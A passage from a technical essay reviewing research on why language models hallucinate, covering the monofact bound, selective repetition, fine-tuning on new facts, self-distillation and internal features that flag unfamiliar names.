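The estimate comes from Alan Turing, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a corpus consists of 1,000 independent statements from the same source, and 200 of them give a fact that appears in no other statement. If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20 per cent chance that the other 999 don't contain its fact. The next statement from the source should therefore have about a 20 per cent chance of giving a fact that isn't in the corpus.

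Statisticians call this probability the missing mass. The monofact rate, here 200/1,000 or 0.2, estimates it. The 200 facts are all in the corpus, and their number only indicates how often facts outside it would come up.

### From missing facts to false statements

The theorem concerns a model that generates statements freely, without a question to answer. It also depends on how well calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30 per cent of the days given a 30 per cent chance of rain. For a language model, Kalai and Vempala group together all the statements to which the model gives similar probabilities. They then compare each statement's probability with the average true probability in its group:

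miscalibration = ½ Σ |p̄(y) − g(y)|

Here g(y) is the probability that the model generates statement y, p̄(y) is the average probability of the statements in y's group in the source of the training text, and the sum runs over all plausible statements, true and false. The result lies between 0 and 1.

If 20 per cent of the source's future statements will be new, a calibrated model must give about 20 per cent of its probability to statements that are not in the corpus. Kalai and Vempala assume that false statements vastly outnumber true ones and that the facts are arbitrary, so nothing in the corpus shows which unseen statements are true. Nearly all of the 20 per cent then falls on false statements. A model that only recited its training text would make no errors, but it would give the missing facts no probability, so its miscalibration would be at least about 0.2.

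The full bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

false-statement rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 3e^(−s)/δ − √(6 ln(6/δ)/n)

The number of training statements is n, and e^(−s) is the largest possible ratio of true to false statements. With a monofact rate of 0.2 and a miscalibration of 0.05, the first two terms give a minimum of 0.15. In a corpus of 1,000 statements, however, the last term is about 0.20 at 99 per cent confidence, so the theorem guarantees nothing. With a million statements, 200,000 of them seen once, the last term drops to 0.006 and the minimum is about 0.14.

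That figure holds only if the third term is negligible, as it is for whole biographies, which have an enormous number of false versions. A birthday has only 364 false alternatives, which makes the third term 0.82 and the bound useless.

In general, this minimum cannot be raised. Kalai and Vempala describe a program that usually recites a fact from the corpus but, with probability equal to the monofact rate, picks an unseen statement at random. The program would be useless as a language model, but it is almost perfectly calibrated, and its false-statement rate never exceeds the monofact rate.

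The bound applies separately to each kind of fact. Books and articles usually appear in several places, such as publication lists and other people's bibliographies, so monofacts should be rare among references. Yet language models have been notorious for making up references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that these errors have other causes, such as limited model capacity.

### Setting the monofact rate

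In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. PNAS published the paper in February 2026, with Kalai and Vempala as reviewers.

They copied each true fact a random number of times, drawn from a Pareto distribution with density γ/x^(γ+1) for x ≥ 1, and then drew the training statements at random from all the copies. When γ is small, a few facts are extremely common and the monofact rate is low, while nearly every fact appears once when γ is large.

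The first experiments used statements from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Miao and Kearns trained word-pair models, which only count how often one item follows another, on 10,000 statements at a time. The model generates a statement by picking an actor, then a co-star who followed that actor in training, then a film that followed that co-star. Because each choice depends only on the previous item, the statement can pair the actor with a film that only the co-star was in.

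As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 per cent, the share of false statements rose roughly in a straight line from about 0 to about 50 per cent. This is compatible with the bound because miscalibration also rose. But a forecast equal to the monofact rate would have been about twice the actual share of false statements. Miao and Kearns found that the size of the effect varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they treat the relationship as qualitative.

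The number of different facts also changed with the monofact rate. If every fact appears at least twice, 10,000 statements can contain at most 5,000 different facts, whereas at a monofact rate of 100 per cent they contain 10,000. A word-pair model has more items to mix up in the second case, which may explain part of the rise.

Miao and Kearns then fine-tuned two sizes each of T5 and GPT-2 on biographies of fictional people. They created 10,000 biographies, each with seven attributes including the name, and varied the monofact rate from 15.5 to 99.8 per cent. They measured false statements in biographies the models wrote freely, and errors in completing prompts such as a person's name followed by "'s birthday is". Models trained on data with fewer monofacts did better on both measures and learned sooner, in line with Zucchet and colleagues' results on uneven exposure.

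### Repeating a few examples on purpose

Since miscalibration lowers the minimum share of false statements, Miao and Kearns tried increasing it deliberately by repeating some of the training examples. In the word-pair models, counting 312 of 5,000 statements one extra time halved the share of false statements in some cases. The effect was largest at high monofact rates. Counting every statement twice had no effect, because it left the proportions unchanged.

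In one fine-tuning run, the researchers used data with a monofact rate of 27.65 per cent. They trained the smaller T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run, then repeated 5 per cent of the biographies ten times. The false-statement rate dropped by roughly 40 per cent. Errors on prompted completions stayed close to their level before the repetition began, but they continued to fall when the model was trained without repetition, so the method left the model less accurate than normal training would have.

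The best time to repeat examples depended on the type of model, and repeating them at the wrong time could do harm. The table shows the effect on false statements.

| Models | Repetition late in training | Repetition early in training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small and T5-Large | Fewer | Little change | Little change |
| GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 Large | More | 8–10% fewer | Little change |

GPT-2 processes a single text from left to right, as most chatbots do, while T5 has a separate component for reading its input. GPT-2's 8 to 10 per cent is therefore a better guide than T5's 40 per cent to what selective repetition might do for a chatbot, though all four models are small and old.

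Miao and Kearns think the method works by shifting probability towards the repeated facts, so that the model produces them more often and makes fewer uncertain statements when it writes freely. This would lower the share of false statements without teaching the model anything about people missing from the corpus, so it would not help a user who asks about one of them. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. They chose the repeated examples at random and suggest that repeating only monofacts might work better, but they did not test this.

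### Can a model avoid the errors by giving up calibration?

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether an uncalibrated model could escape the bound. They define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it generates a statement that is not in its training data. Under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions about facts, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ, whether or not the model is calibrated:

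false-statement rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(δU))

K is the largest possible number of facts and U is the number of unseen statements. If U is a million times K, then at 99 per cent confidence, at least 99.99 per cent of the probability the model gives to new statements goes to false ones. Miscalibration can therefore help only if the model generates fewer new statements, which fits Miao and Kearns's explanation of selective repetition.

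The result depends heavily on the assumption that every unseen statement is equally likely to be true. In this framework, a fact is any statement the source of the corpus could produce, so even a true statement counts as a hallucination if the source would never produce it.

In another, looser test, Das and Srivastava trained simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews. Models that produced more new text also produced more text that human and AI judges did not accept as a review. But the judges considered only whether the text could be a review, so this is evidence about implausible writing more than false facts.

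### Adding questions and the option to abstain

People usually ask a chatbot questions, which it can decline to answer. In 2025, Kalai and colleagues extended the theorem to cover questions and the option not to answer them, starting from a more general result that links generating statements to judging them.

Imagine a test in which half the statements are valid ones from real text and half are false ones picked uniformly at random. There are V possible valid statements and E possible false ones. The test uses the model as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/E. Then:

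error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − V/E − calibration gap

The calibration gap is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the threshold and those statements' share of real text.

The proof considers the judge's two possible mistakes. The first is to accept a false statement. Such a statement has a weight of 1/(2E) in the test, but the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice that weight. The second is to reject a valid statement because its probability is too low. If there is no calibration gap, the statements below the threshold have the same total probability in the model as in real text. The valid ones among them account for at most V/E of that probability, because each has at most 1/E, so the rest must belong to false statements.

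For questions with arbitrary answers, the more general result leads back to facts seen once. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, define the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question receives an answer exactly once, not counting abstentions. With N training examples and at least E wrong answers to each question, the following holds with 99 per cent probability:

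error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − calibration gap

For birthdays, 2/E is only about 0.005, so this version gives a useful minimum where the original could not. With a singleton rate of 20 per cent and no calibration gap, that minimum is about 8 per cent for a million training examples and 18 per cent for 100 million.

Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem. A model that imitates the text will learn to say "I don't know" about as often as the phrase appears there, but not necessarily in response to the questions it can't answer.

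The bound does not make invention inevitable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers a fixed set of questions from a database and responds "I don't know" to everything else. It makes no errors but is badly calibrated. Pretraining pushes models towards calibration because a simple rescaling of a miscalibrated model's probabilities would lower the loss. Later training can move them away from it. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards, although the theorem uses a different measure of calibration. In OpenAI's summary of the work, Kalai and colleagues list the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, because models can abstain.

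### Why rarity is not the same as absence

The monofact rate estimates what is missing only if the training statements are independent samples. Those from Hron and colleagues' knowledge graph were not. Every triple in the full training set appeared once, so the monofact rate was 100 per cent, yet they had held out only about 0.004 per cent of the triples. Removing duplicates from web text creates a similar problem, because it raises the number of monofacts even if no fact has disappeared.

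Miao and Kearns argue that their results challenge the practice of removing all duplicates. Their experiments show that repetition can change what a model generates. But removing only duplicates leaves every fact in the training data, so Kalai and Vempala's theorem gives no reason to expect the model to invent more.

A fact that appears once was still in the training data, so a model that gets it wrong has failed either to store it or to extract it. Models probably often fail to store such facts, since Lu and colleagues' model memorised almost nothing accurately in fewer than 35 passes. These errors are in addition to those the theorem describes, because its minimum would apply even to a model with a perfect memory. Miao and Kearns describe monofacts as the facts most vulnerable to hallucination, which is plausible but does not follow from the theorem.

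The false-statement rate also combines invention and misrecall. A biography counts as false whether the model invented it for somebody who never appeared in training or misrecalled the employer of somebody who did. A high monofact rate is therefore a warning that a calibrated model will make things up, but it can't show whether a particular wrong answer is an invention.

### When new statements can be true

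In science, unlike in a corpus of random biographies, known facts can make some unseen statements more likely to be true than others. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026) adapts the theorem to this case. It assumes a "frontier" of unseen statements, each with a moderate chance of being true. If the frontier statements that a model generates are true with average probability γ, the expected ratio of discoveries to false statements is γ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.2, that is one discovery for every four false statements.

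The researchers fine-tuned two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, to propose a material's formula from its chemical elements, desired properties and crystal structure. The materials used for training came from a November 2024 version of a public database, and those used for testing first appeared in the September 2025 version. Raising the monofact rate from 0 to 100 per cent steadily increased the number of correct new formulas. A second task, proposing edits to DNA sequences, showed the same pattern. When the researchers tested gpt-oss-20b on unseen materials from the 2024 database, both discoveries and false answers increased.

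Uzunoglu and colleagues also separated the monofact rate from the variety of the training data, which Miao and Kearns had not done. They kept the number of examples at 10,000 and the number of chemical systems (combinations of elements) at 5,000, while varying how many systems appeared only once. Discoveries still increased with the monofact rate. As the theory predicts, the relationship disappeared when they trained for three or five passes instead of one, because the extra passes made calibration worse at high monofact rates.

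These experiments do not test the original bound directly, because a monofact here is a chemical system that appears once, rather than a statement that appears once. Water and hydrogen peroxide both belong to the hydrogen–oxygen system, so a training set of one example of each has no monofacts, even though each compound appears only once.

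## Why does learning new facts damage old ones?

When developers fine-tune a model on facts that are new to it, the model may start giving wrong answers to questions it used to answer correctly. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, using Google's PaLM 2 and questions about real facts from Wikipedia.

They first sorted the facts by how well the model knew them, asking each question many times with different example questions and answers in the prompt. A fact was highly known if the model's most probable answer was always right, maybe known if it was sometimes right, weakly known if the right answer came up only when they sampled the model's answers at random, and unknown if it never came up.

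The model learned unknown facts more slowly than it learned to answer questions about known ones. As it learned more unknown facts, its accuracy on other questions fell roughly linearly. After training on unknown facts alone, it answered 95.6 per cent of highly known questions correctly if training stopped early, but only 55.8 per cent if training continued until it had learned the new facts. Replacing the answers to the unknown questions with "I don't know" also reduced the damage.

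In this work, a hallucination is a wrong answer to a question that the model could answer before. Kaplan and colleagues use the same definition, and Dang and colleagues also test the model on people whose biographies it has read. These studies are therefore mostly about forgetting, and are better evidence about misrecall than about invention. Zucchet and colleagues instead use the word for confident predictions about people the model has never seen, and treat the loss of old knowledge as a separate effect.

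Testing a model can't prove that a real fact is new to it, because the model may have stored the fact without being able to produce it in answer to questions, as Allen-Zhu and Li's one-biography experiment showed. Gekhman and colleagues estimated that they had misclassified about 3 per cent of the facts they labelled unknown. Researchers can be sure that a fact about a fictional person is new to the model. If they also trained the model on the old facts, they know how often those facts appeared in its training.

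### A collapse within a few hundred steps

Zucchet and colleagues controlled both the old facts and the new ones. They trained a model on 64,000 fictional people, then continued training it on biographies of new people only. Within a few hundred steps, its loss on the original people had risen close to the no-knowledge baseline, while it had learned almost nothing about the new ones. Adding more new people made the damage worse. The model eventually learned about the new people, but much more slowly than it had lost the old facts.

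The model still predicted some attributes correctly when its loss was near the baseline, so a loss that high doesn't mean it had forgotten everyone. Confident mistakes add so much to the average loss that they can offset the low loss on facts the model still remembers.

The researchers also tried replay, mixing biographies of the original people into the new training data. Much of the initial drop still occurred, but replay helped the model recover some of the lost knowledge later.

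Further training can apparently strengthen a model's memory of people it has already seen without the damage that comes from learning about new ones. In another run, the model had seen 8,000 people often and 120,000 rarely, and its accuracy on the rare ones was about 50 per cent. Further training on the rare people raised this to nearly 70 per cent without a sudden collapse.

### When every question of one kind is about strangers

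Dang and colleagues studied how far the damage spreads. Their fictional people have four attributes: birth year, death year, major and university. After training a model on the biographies, they fine-tuned it to answer questions about some of the people. They also trained four variants, each time replacing all the questions about one attribute with questions about people the model had never seen.

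The table shows the percentage of correct answers about other people whose biographies the model was trained on. The last column covers real facts from Wikidata.

| Attribute with only unknown people | Birth year | Death year | Major | University | Real facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9 | 65.0 | 51.9 | 44.2 | 19.9 |
| Birth year | 25.2 | 61.8 | 51.3 | 43.0 | 17.9 |
| Death year | 52.1 | 32.2 | 51.1 | 42.6 | 16.8 |
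| Major | 53.9 | 62.7 | 24.4 | 44.5 | 16.5 |
| University | 52.8 | 63.5 | 50.8 | 17.9 | 14.3 |

Accuracy on the affected attribute fell by half or more. Accuracy on the other three attributes fell little, probably because the model was still training on questions about known people for those. Accuracy on real facts, which had no such protection, fell by 10 to 28 per cent. In larger models, accuracy on the affected attribute also fell, by an average of 81 per cent in one with 8 billion parameters and 74 per cent in one with 32 billion, although the training settings were different.

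A few unknown people could do a lot of harm if they were the only examples for an attribute. Accuracy declined slowly as the researchers replaced a growing share of the known people with unknown ones, until unknown people dominated. But when they removed the remaining known people, accuracy dropped sharply even if there were few unknown people.

The damage also spread more easily between questions with similar wording than between questions with similar meanings. The researchers trained models on reasoning tasks about unknown people, such as saying whether someone's birth year is odd, then tested them on variations of each task involving people they had read about.

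| Test question compared with the training question | Average fall in performance (%) |
|---|---|
| The same question | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 5.9 |

For example, asking whether the birth year is even uses nearly the same words as the original question but has a different meaning. Performance fell far more on such questions than on paraphrases that shared few words with the original.

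Ending training with a little familiar material repaired much of the damage. Dang and colleagues first trained a model only on unknown people, then finished with questions about known people, which made up 20 per cent of all the training data. The model was almost as accurate as one trained only on known people, and slightly more accurate on real facts. Spreading the same questions throughout training worked less well. Even 5 per cent at the end helped considerably, including on attributes that the final questions did not cover.

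### Fictional places that sound real

Kaplan and colleagues first repeated the 2024 experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B, using 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts. The model's accuracy on other well-known facts reached 93 per cent as it learned the question format, then fell by about 15 points as it learned the unknown facts. When the training data contained only known facts, accuracy ended at 95.8 per cent. Accuracy fell more, from about 64 to 43 per cent, on facts that the model had previously got right only with some prompts.

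To find out what makes a new fact harmful, the researchers then ran the Bergadena experiment described earlier, teaching the model which country each of many fictional places is in. They built some of the places' names from pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena from Bergamo and Pasadena, and gave the other places random identifiers. The number of new facts ranged from 1,000 to 1 million, and the model learned all of them in every case.

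Training on a million name-like places reduced accuracy on real places by 39 percentage points from its peak, while training on random identifiers reduced it by 0 to 4 points, regardless of how many there were. In a separate comparison at a million facts, replacing the real countries with made-up ones or random labels made almost no difference. Accuracy still fell by 38 to 41 points with name-like places and by about 4 with random identifiers.

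The researchers also made intermediate kinds of names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place name with fragments of random identifiers. Before fine-tuning, they measured how similar the model's internal representation of each kind of name was to those of real cities, where a similarity of 1 means the representations point in the same direction. They then taught the model 10,000 facts for each kind of name.

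| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| One piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Because the similarities come from the model before it learned any of these facts, they can't be a result of the damage.

The fictional and real places share the same countries, so learning that a fictional place is in Italy could push the model towards the right answer for Milan. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) avoids such overlap. It fine-tunes a model on up to 1,000 fictional people and tests it on 422 real facts that the model previously got right. The fictional people's attributes are chosen so that their first tokens differ from those of the answers to those facts.

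### Why the harm depends on similarity

The reason can be shown with a simplified version of the derivation by Kaplan and colleagues. Suppose the model represents each place by a key k, as in the lookup account of recall, and has a list of weights w for each country. A country's score for a place is the product w · k, and the highest score wins. To teach the model that Bergadena is in Greece, a training step changes the weights for Greece:

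new weights = old weights + η(1 − p) × key of Bergadena

Here η is the step size and p is the probability that the model already gives to Greece. But the model uses the same weights to score Greece for every other place, so its score for Milan changes as well:

change for Milan = η(1 − p) × (key of Bergadena · key of Milan)

The last factor is the overlap between the two keys. If it is zero, the step has no effect on Milan.

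Suppose that learning about Bergadena raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 10, and that Italy's score for Milan is 5 higher than Greece's. If Bergadena's key has length 1 and its overlap with Milan's key is 0.7, Greece's score for Milan rises by 7 and the model now puts Milan in Greece. If the overlap is 0.1, Greece's score rises by only 1 and the model still puts Milan in Italy.

The same training step lowers the scores of the countries that the model wrongly predicted for Bergadena. If it had predicted Italy because the name sounds Italian, the step also lowers Italy's score for Milan. This could help explain why Zucchet and colleagues' model lost old facts before it learned new ones. The model started with confident but wrong predictions about the new people, which training had to undo first. If those predictions were based on facts about people with similar names, undoing them would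 also weaken the model's memory of those facts.

With many new facts, the pushes towards different countries partly cancel out. Kaplan and colleagues estimate that the typical disturbance to an old fact grows as follows, where M is the number of new facts:

disturbance ∝ η × √(M × average squared overlap)

The model forgets an old fact when the disturbance from learning new facts is larger than the correct answer's lead over other answers. This would explain why the new learning damaged facts more when the model knew them less securely.

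The formula works less well across experiments of different sizes. If we use the similarities in the table as overlaps, a million random identifiers should cause about six times as much disturbance as 10,000 name-like places, but they caused less forgetting, about 4 points compared with 10.3. Perhaps much of the measured similarity is common to all names. Pushes through this shared part would largely cancel out, because the researchers spread the fictional places roughly evenly over the countries. Kaplan and colleagues describe their account as qualitative. It also assumes that the keys stay fixed during fine-tuning, although their measurements show that the model's representations of old places move.

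### Learning new facts without losing old ones

Kaplan and colleagues greatly reduced the damage with self-distillation, which penalises a model for moving too far from its own earlier predictions. They trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a frozen copy called the teacher. They then trained the model on known and unknown facts together with a new loss:

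loss = prediction loss + λ × divergence from the teacher

The divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, used earlier to measure unfounded confidence. Here it is calculated between the teacher's next-token probabilities and the model's. The researchers set λ, the weight of the penalty, to 1. They calculated the penalty on the fine-tuning examples, so they did not need a list of the old facts they wanted to protect.

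Self-distillation cut the drop in accuracy on old facts from about 15 points to 2, while the model learned nearly as many new facts as before. The table compares self-distillation with other methods. Where the researchers tried several settings for a method, the table shows the results for the best one.

| Method | Old facts correct (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0 | 94.6 |
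| Penalty for moving parameters away from an earlier copy | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| Larger penalty for moving parameters that seem important | 82.6 | 94.8 |
| LoRA | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |
| Training only the attention layers | 93.1 | 1.0 |

Training only the attention layers protected the old facts because the model learned almost no new ones. This method may help developers teach a model a format or style without adding facts. In models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, however, the researchers had to train only one part of the attention layers to get the same protection.

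The derivation suggests why penalising changes in predictions works better than penalising changes in parameters. A general penalty on parameter changes is the same whichever old facts overlap with the new ones. A penalty on changes in predictions discourages the model from lowering the probability of answers that were previously plausible, such as Italy for Bergadena. The model can still learn the new fact by making Greece the most probable answer without becoming almost certain of it.

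Another test supports this explanation. When the researchers applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens (about 0.05 per cent of the vocabulary), the model lost about 3 points. When they applied it to 76 random tokens instead, the model lost about 10 points, the same as with standard fine-tuning in that experiment.

Self-distillation also helped with Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and responses. Standard fine-tuning on 15,000 of its examples left accuracy on well-known facts 7.4 points below the best level reached in any run, compared with 1.7 points for self-distillation. The test had only 229 questions, so each one counts for about 0.4 points.

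### Is it interference, lack of room or a bad habit?

Lack of capacity, the simplest alternative to interference, probably doesn't explain why new facts damage old ones. Storing which of about 200 countries each of a million places is in takes roughly 8 million bits, or about a quarter of 1 per cent of what a model of this size could hold at Allen-Zhu and Li's two bits per parameter. Random identifiers also did far less harm than name-like places, even though they take up as much room.

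Another possible explanation is that fine-tuning teaches the model to guess. If the training data always gives an answer, even to questions the model knows nothing about, the model may learn to produce plausible answers without recalling anything. Kaplan and colleagues argue that this habit should cause similar harm whether the new names look like real names or are random. Their results count against a habit that affects every question. But a model could learn to guess mainly when a name resembles those in the new data, which would produce the same pattern as interference.

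The results of Dang and colleagues fit the habit explanation quite well. Their models did worst when an attribute had no known examples, and a few known examples at the end of training repaired much of the damage. The damage also hardly depended on how many new facts the models had learned, though it should have grown with that number if the new facts were overwriting the old ones. The main model had learned about half of the new facts after 3 passes through the data and more than 95 per cent after 20, yet the average loss of accuracy on the affected attribute was about 54 per cent after 3 passes and 49 per cent after 20.

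These models may not have forgotten anything. Dang and colleagues compared models fine-tuned on different questions, not the same model before and after fine-tuning. The baseline was fine-tuned on birth-year questions about people it had already learned about, which would have taught it to retrieve the birth years it had stored. The variant whose birth-year questions were all about unfamiliar people did not get this training.

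In Kaplan and colleagues' experiment with real facts, half of the training questions were about facts the model already knew, which should have protected it from this problem. The model also answered the old questions correctly at first, then lost accuracy as it learned the new facts. Interference therefore explains that result better. Interference also fits the collapse that Zucchet and colleagues observed, because their model was trained on biographies throughout and never had to learn a question format.

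### Does the model stop attending to the name?

Dang and colleagues propose that learning new facts weakens the model's attention to the person's name, so that it relies too much on the other words in the question. They measured attention to the name just before the model produced the answer, averaged over the middle and later layers. Models trained on more unknown people attended less to the name and were less accurate. Their proposal would also explain why the damage spreads between questions with similar wording.

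Zucchet and colleagues considered a similar explanation and largely rejected it, because attention patterns in their model changed little while its knowledge collapsed. They also reproduced the main effects in a tiny network without attention, which had one layer of 256 hidden units and learned to match 8,192 random keys to 30 possible values. When they trained it on new pairs, it quickly lost the old ones, and replay again helped only partly.

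The two findings may be compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Zucchet and colleagues followed one model through fine-tuning. Dang and colleagues compared a model trained on unknown people with one trained on known people, and found that training on known people increases attention to names. At least part of the gap between their two models could therefore come from this increase, which the other model did not show. The tasks also differed. A model that continues training on biographies can keep using the same attention patterns, while a model being trained to answer questions has to learn which words matter.

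Dang and colleagues also tested the explanation by penalising changes in the output of the attention layers during fine-tuning. This substantially reduced the damage to the affected attribute and to real facts, which suggests that changes in these layers contribute to it. But for real facts, accuracy improved even though attention to the name fell further than without the penalty, so weaker attention to the name can't fully explain those errors.

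Learning new facts can damage old ones even when the attention layers' own parameters stay fixed. When Kaplan and colleagues froze those parameters and trained only the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, accuracy on old facts ended at 78.2 per cent, almost the same as with standard fine-tuning. The attention patterns could still have shifted, because the feed-forward layers change the information that later attention layers receive.

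### Are the old facts gone?

A wrong answer after fine-tuning doesn't show whether the model has lost the fact or can no longer retrieve it. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that some of the forgetting they measured may be failed recall, and one of their results suggests this. When they fine-tuned a model only on facts it knew well, its accuracy on other, weakly known facts fell from 15–17 per cent to 4–5 per cent, even though it had learned no new facts that could have overwritten them.

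The damage Zucchet and colleagues measured probably goes deeper, because their model failed to complete sentences like those in the biographies it had learned from. By that test, much of the knowledge was no longer stored, but some must have survived in a form the test did not detect. When they trained a model on one group of people after another, its performance on an earlier group sometimes dropped and then improved again, although the training text no longer mentioned anyone in that group. The model can't have relearned their attributes from other people's biographies, since each person's attributes are independent of everyone else's.

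## Can misrecall and invention be told apart by looking at the model?

A wrong answer looks the same whether or not the model has stored the right one, but the activations that produced it may differ. To tell misrecall from invention, researchers would need one internal sign that the person in the question was not in the model's training data, and another that the model has stored the requested fact but failed to produce it. They have found good candidates for the first sign, but the evidence for the second is much weaker.

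### Features that respond to unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the first sign in two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of features, only a few of which are active at any time:

activations ≈ constant + Σ aⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is the direction that represents feature j, and aⱼ is how strongly the feature is active.

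The researchers asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They labelled an entity known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, labelled it unknown if every answer was wrong, and dropped the rest. They then scored each feature at the last token of the name:

separation = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

The best features were in the middle layers and worked for all four kinds of entity. In Gemma 2 2B, one feature responded to "Michael Joordan" and to a film called "20 Angry Men", while another responded to Michael Jordan and "12 Angry Men".

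These features also affect what the model does. When the researchers added the "unknown" direction to the activations of the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, it declined to answer nearly all of 100 questions about unknown entities. It even declined a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had declined to discuss. The effects were smaller in the two larger models.

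The "unknown" direction also reduced later layers' attention to the name. Those layers normally use this attention to extract the person's attributes, so the direction could cause misrecall if it became active by mistake for somebody the model had read about.

However, Ferrando and colleagues inferred what the models knew from their answers rather than their training text. That test would probably classify as unknown many of the people whose attributes Allen-Zhu and Li's one-biography model had stored. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and as a check they tried 283 song titles released after the models' training data ended. The "unknown" features were active more often on these titles and the "known" features less often, which suggests that the features respond to new names.

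### Exposure, familiarity or the look of a name?

Made-up names can differ from real ones in ways unrelated to whether they appeared in the model's training data. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested Gemma 2 2B on 50 questions about made-up entities, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. From the fifth layer onwards, a linear classifier separated the two groups perfectly. But many of the made-up names look invented, and the size of the name's vector before the first layer was enough to sort 83 per cent of the questions correctly.

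One part of the model's attention also separated obscure real entities from common ones almost perfectly, which suggests that the signal reflects how familiar a name is, not only how it looks. Galeone and colleagues assumed that the made-up names were absent from the model's training data but did not check.

Srinivas and colleagues had better evidence about exposure, because they could search the Pythia models' training text for a sample of their names. They also asked for replacement names that matched the originals in background, such as Australian-sounding names for the Australian cyclist Allan Peiper. They measured their classifiers by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random real name above a random made-up one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. AUROC exceeded 90 per cent in models with more than 2 billion parameters and was lower in smaller ones.

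The classifiers did worst on questions about where people were born or died, the category whose made-up names appeared most often in the training text. One would expect this if the signal depends on exposure to the names. But the real names were common in that text, so the result doesn't show whether a model would recognise a name it had seen only once or twice.

Suslov combined 40 first names with 50 surnames to make 2,000 fictional people, then fine-tuned Qwen3-0.6B on questions and answers about half of them. The held-out names came from the same lists, so they looked no different from the others. He trained a classifier to predict whether a question concerned people from the fine-tuning data, held-out people or a mix of the two, using the model's activations at the end of the question, before the model answered. He tested the classifier on people who were not in the classifier's training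 data.

The classifier was 67 to 69 per cent accurate overall, but its accuracy differed greatly between kinds of question. The table shows the percentage the classifier sorted correctly in one version of the experiment.

| Question | People from training | Held-out people | A mix of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for one to three attributes per person | 50.9 | 52.8 | 28.7 |
| Asks whether stated facts are correct | 83.5 | 83.7 | 68.9 |
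| All questions, including requests for whole biographies | 70.1 | 74.5 | 52.5 |

The classifier was right on 47 per cent of questions that ask for attributes, compared with 39 per cent for always predicting "held-out". It may have done better on questions that state facts because the model can compare those facts with what it has stored.

Some of the classifier's successes may reflect familiar questions rather than stored facts, because fine-tuning had covered every question that asks for one to three attributes of a single person from the training half. The model is small, though, and the Pythia results suggest that a larger one might carry a clearer signal. Giving the classifier direct access to the model's parameters did not help it predict exposure.

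### A signal that does not reach the answer

A model can invent an answer even when its activations clearly indicate that a name is new. Srinivas and colleagues found that the Pythia models overwhelmingly gave specific completions for made-up names, when a vague one such as "a region in Australia" would have been safer. When given ready-made completions, the smaller models assigned higher probability to vague but correct ones, while the larger models assigned higher probability to specific false ones, even though the larger models' activations separated real from made-up names better. These are base models, and nothing in their training rewards them for being vaguer when a name is unfamiliar.

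Galeone and colleagues found a similar gap in a chat model, which made up answers to about 70 per cent of questions about nonexistent entities. The difference between the model's average activations for nonexistent and real entities gave a direction that separated the two groups perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model decline fewer questions. They also built a refusal direction from words that often begin a refusal, such as "cannot". The cosine between the two directions was −0.06, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

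The researchers had more success with a direction that they based on cautious opening words, such as "Unfortunately", and rotated 15 degrees towards the refusal direction. With it, the model declined 60 per cent of plausible-sounding questions, such as who signed the made-up Treaty of Valmora, up from 13 per cent. It wrongly declined only one of 55 questions about real entities. It isn't clear that the rotation helped, because in an earlier comparison on 20 made-up entities, the model declined 85 per cent without it and 90 per cent with it.

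Galeone and colleagues amplified a feature for unrecognised names up to 50 times and saw no change in refusals. This seems to conflict with the results of Ferrando and colleagues, who got the same model to decline almost every question by adding a single feature. The choice of layer may explain the difference. Galeone and colleagues' feature was in layer 22, which is too late to affect the attention heads in layers 18 and 20 that Ferrando and colleagues found important for extracting attributes.

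Some chat models do decline to answer when a question contains an unfamiliar name. In a small test, Llama 3.2 1B declined every question about a made-up entity, even though its detection and refusal directions were also far apart. Galeone and colleagues conclude that the angle between the two directions doesn't predict how a model will behave.

### Has the model stored this particular fact?

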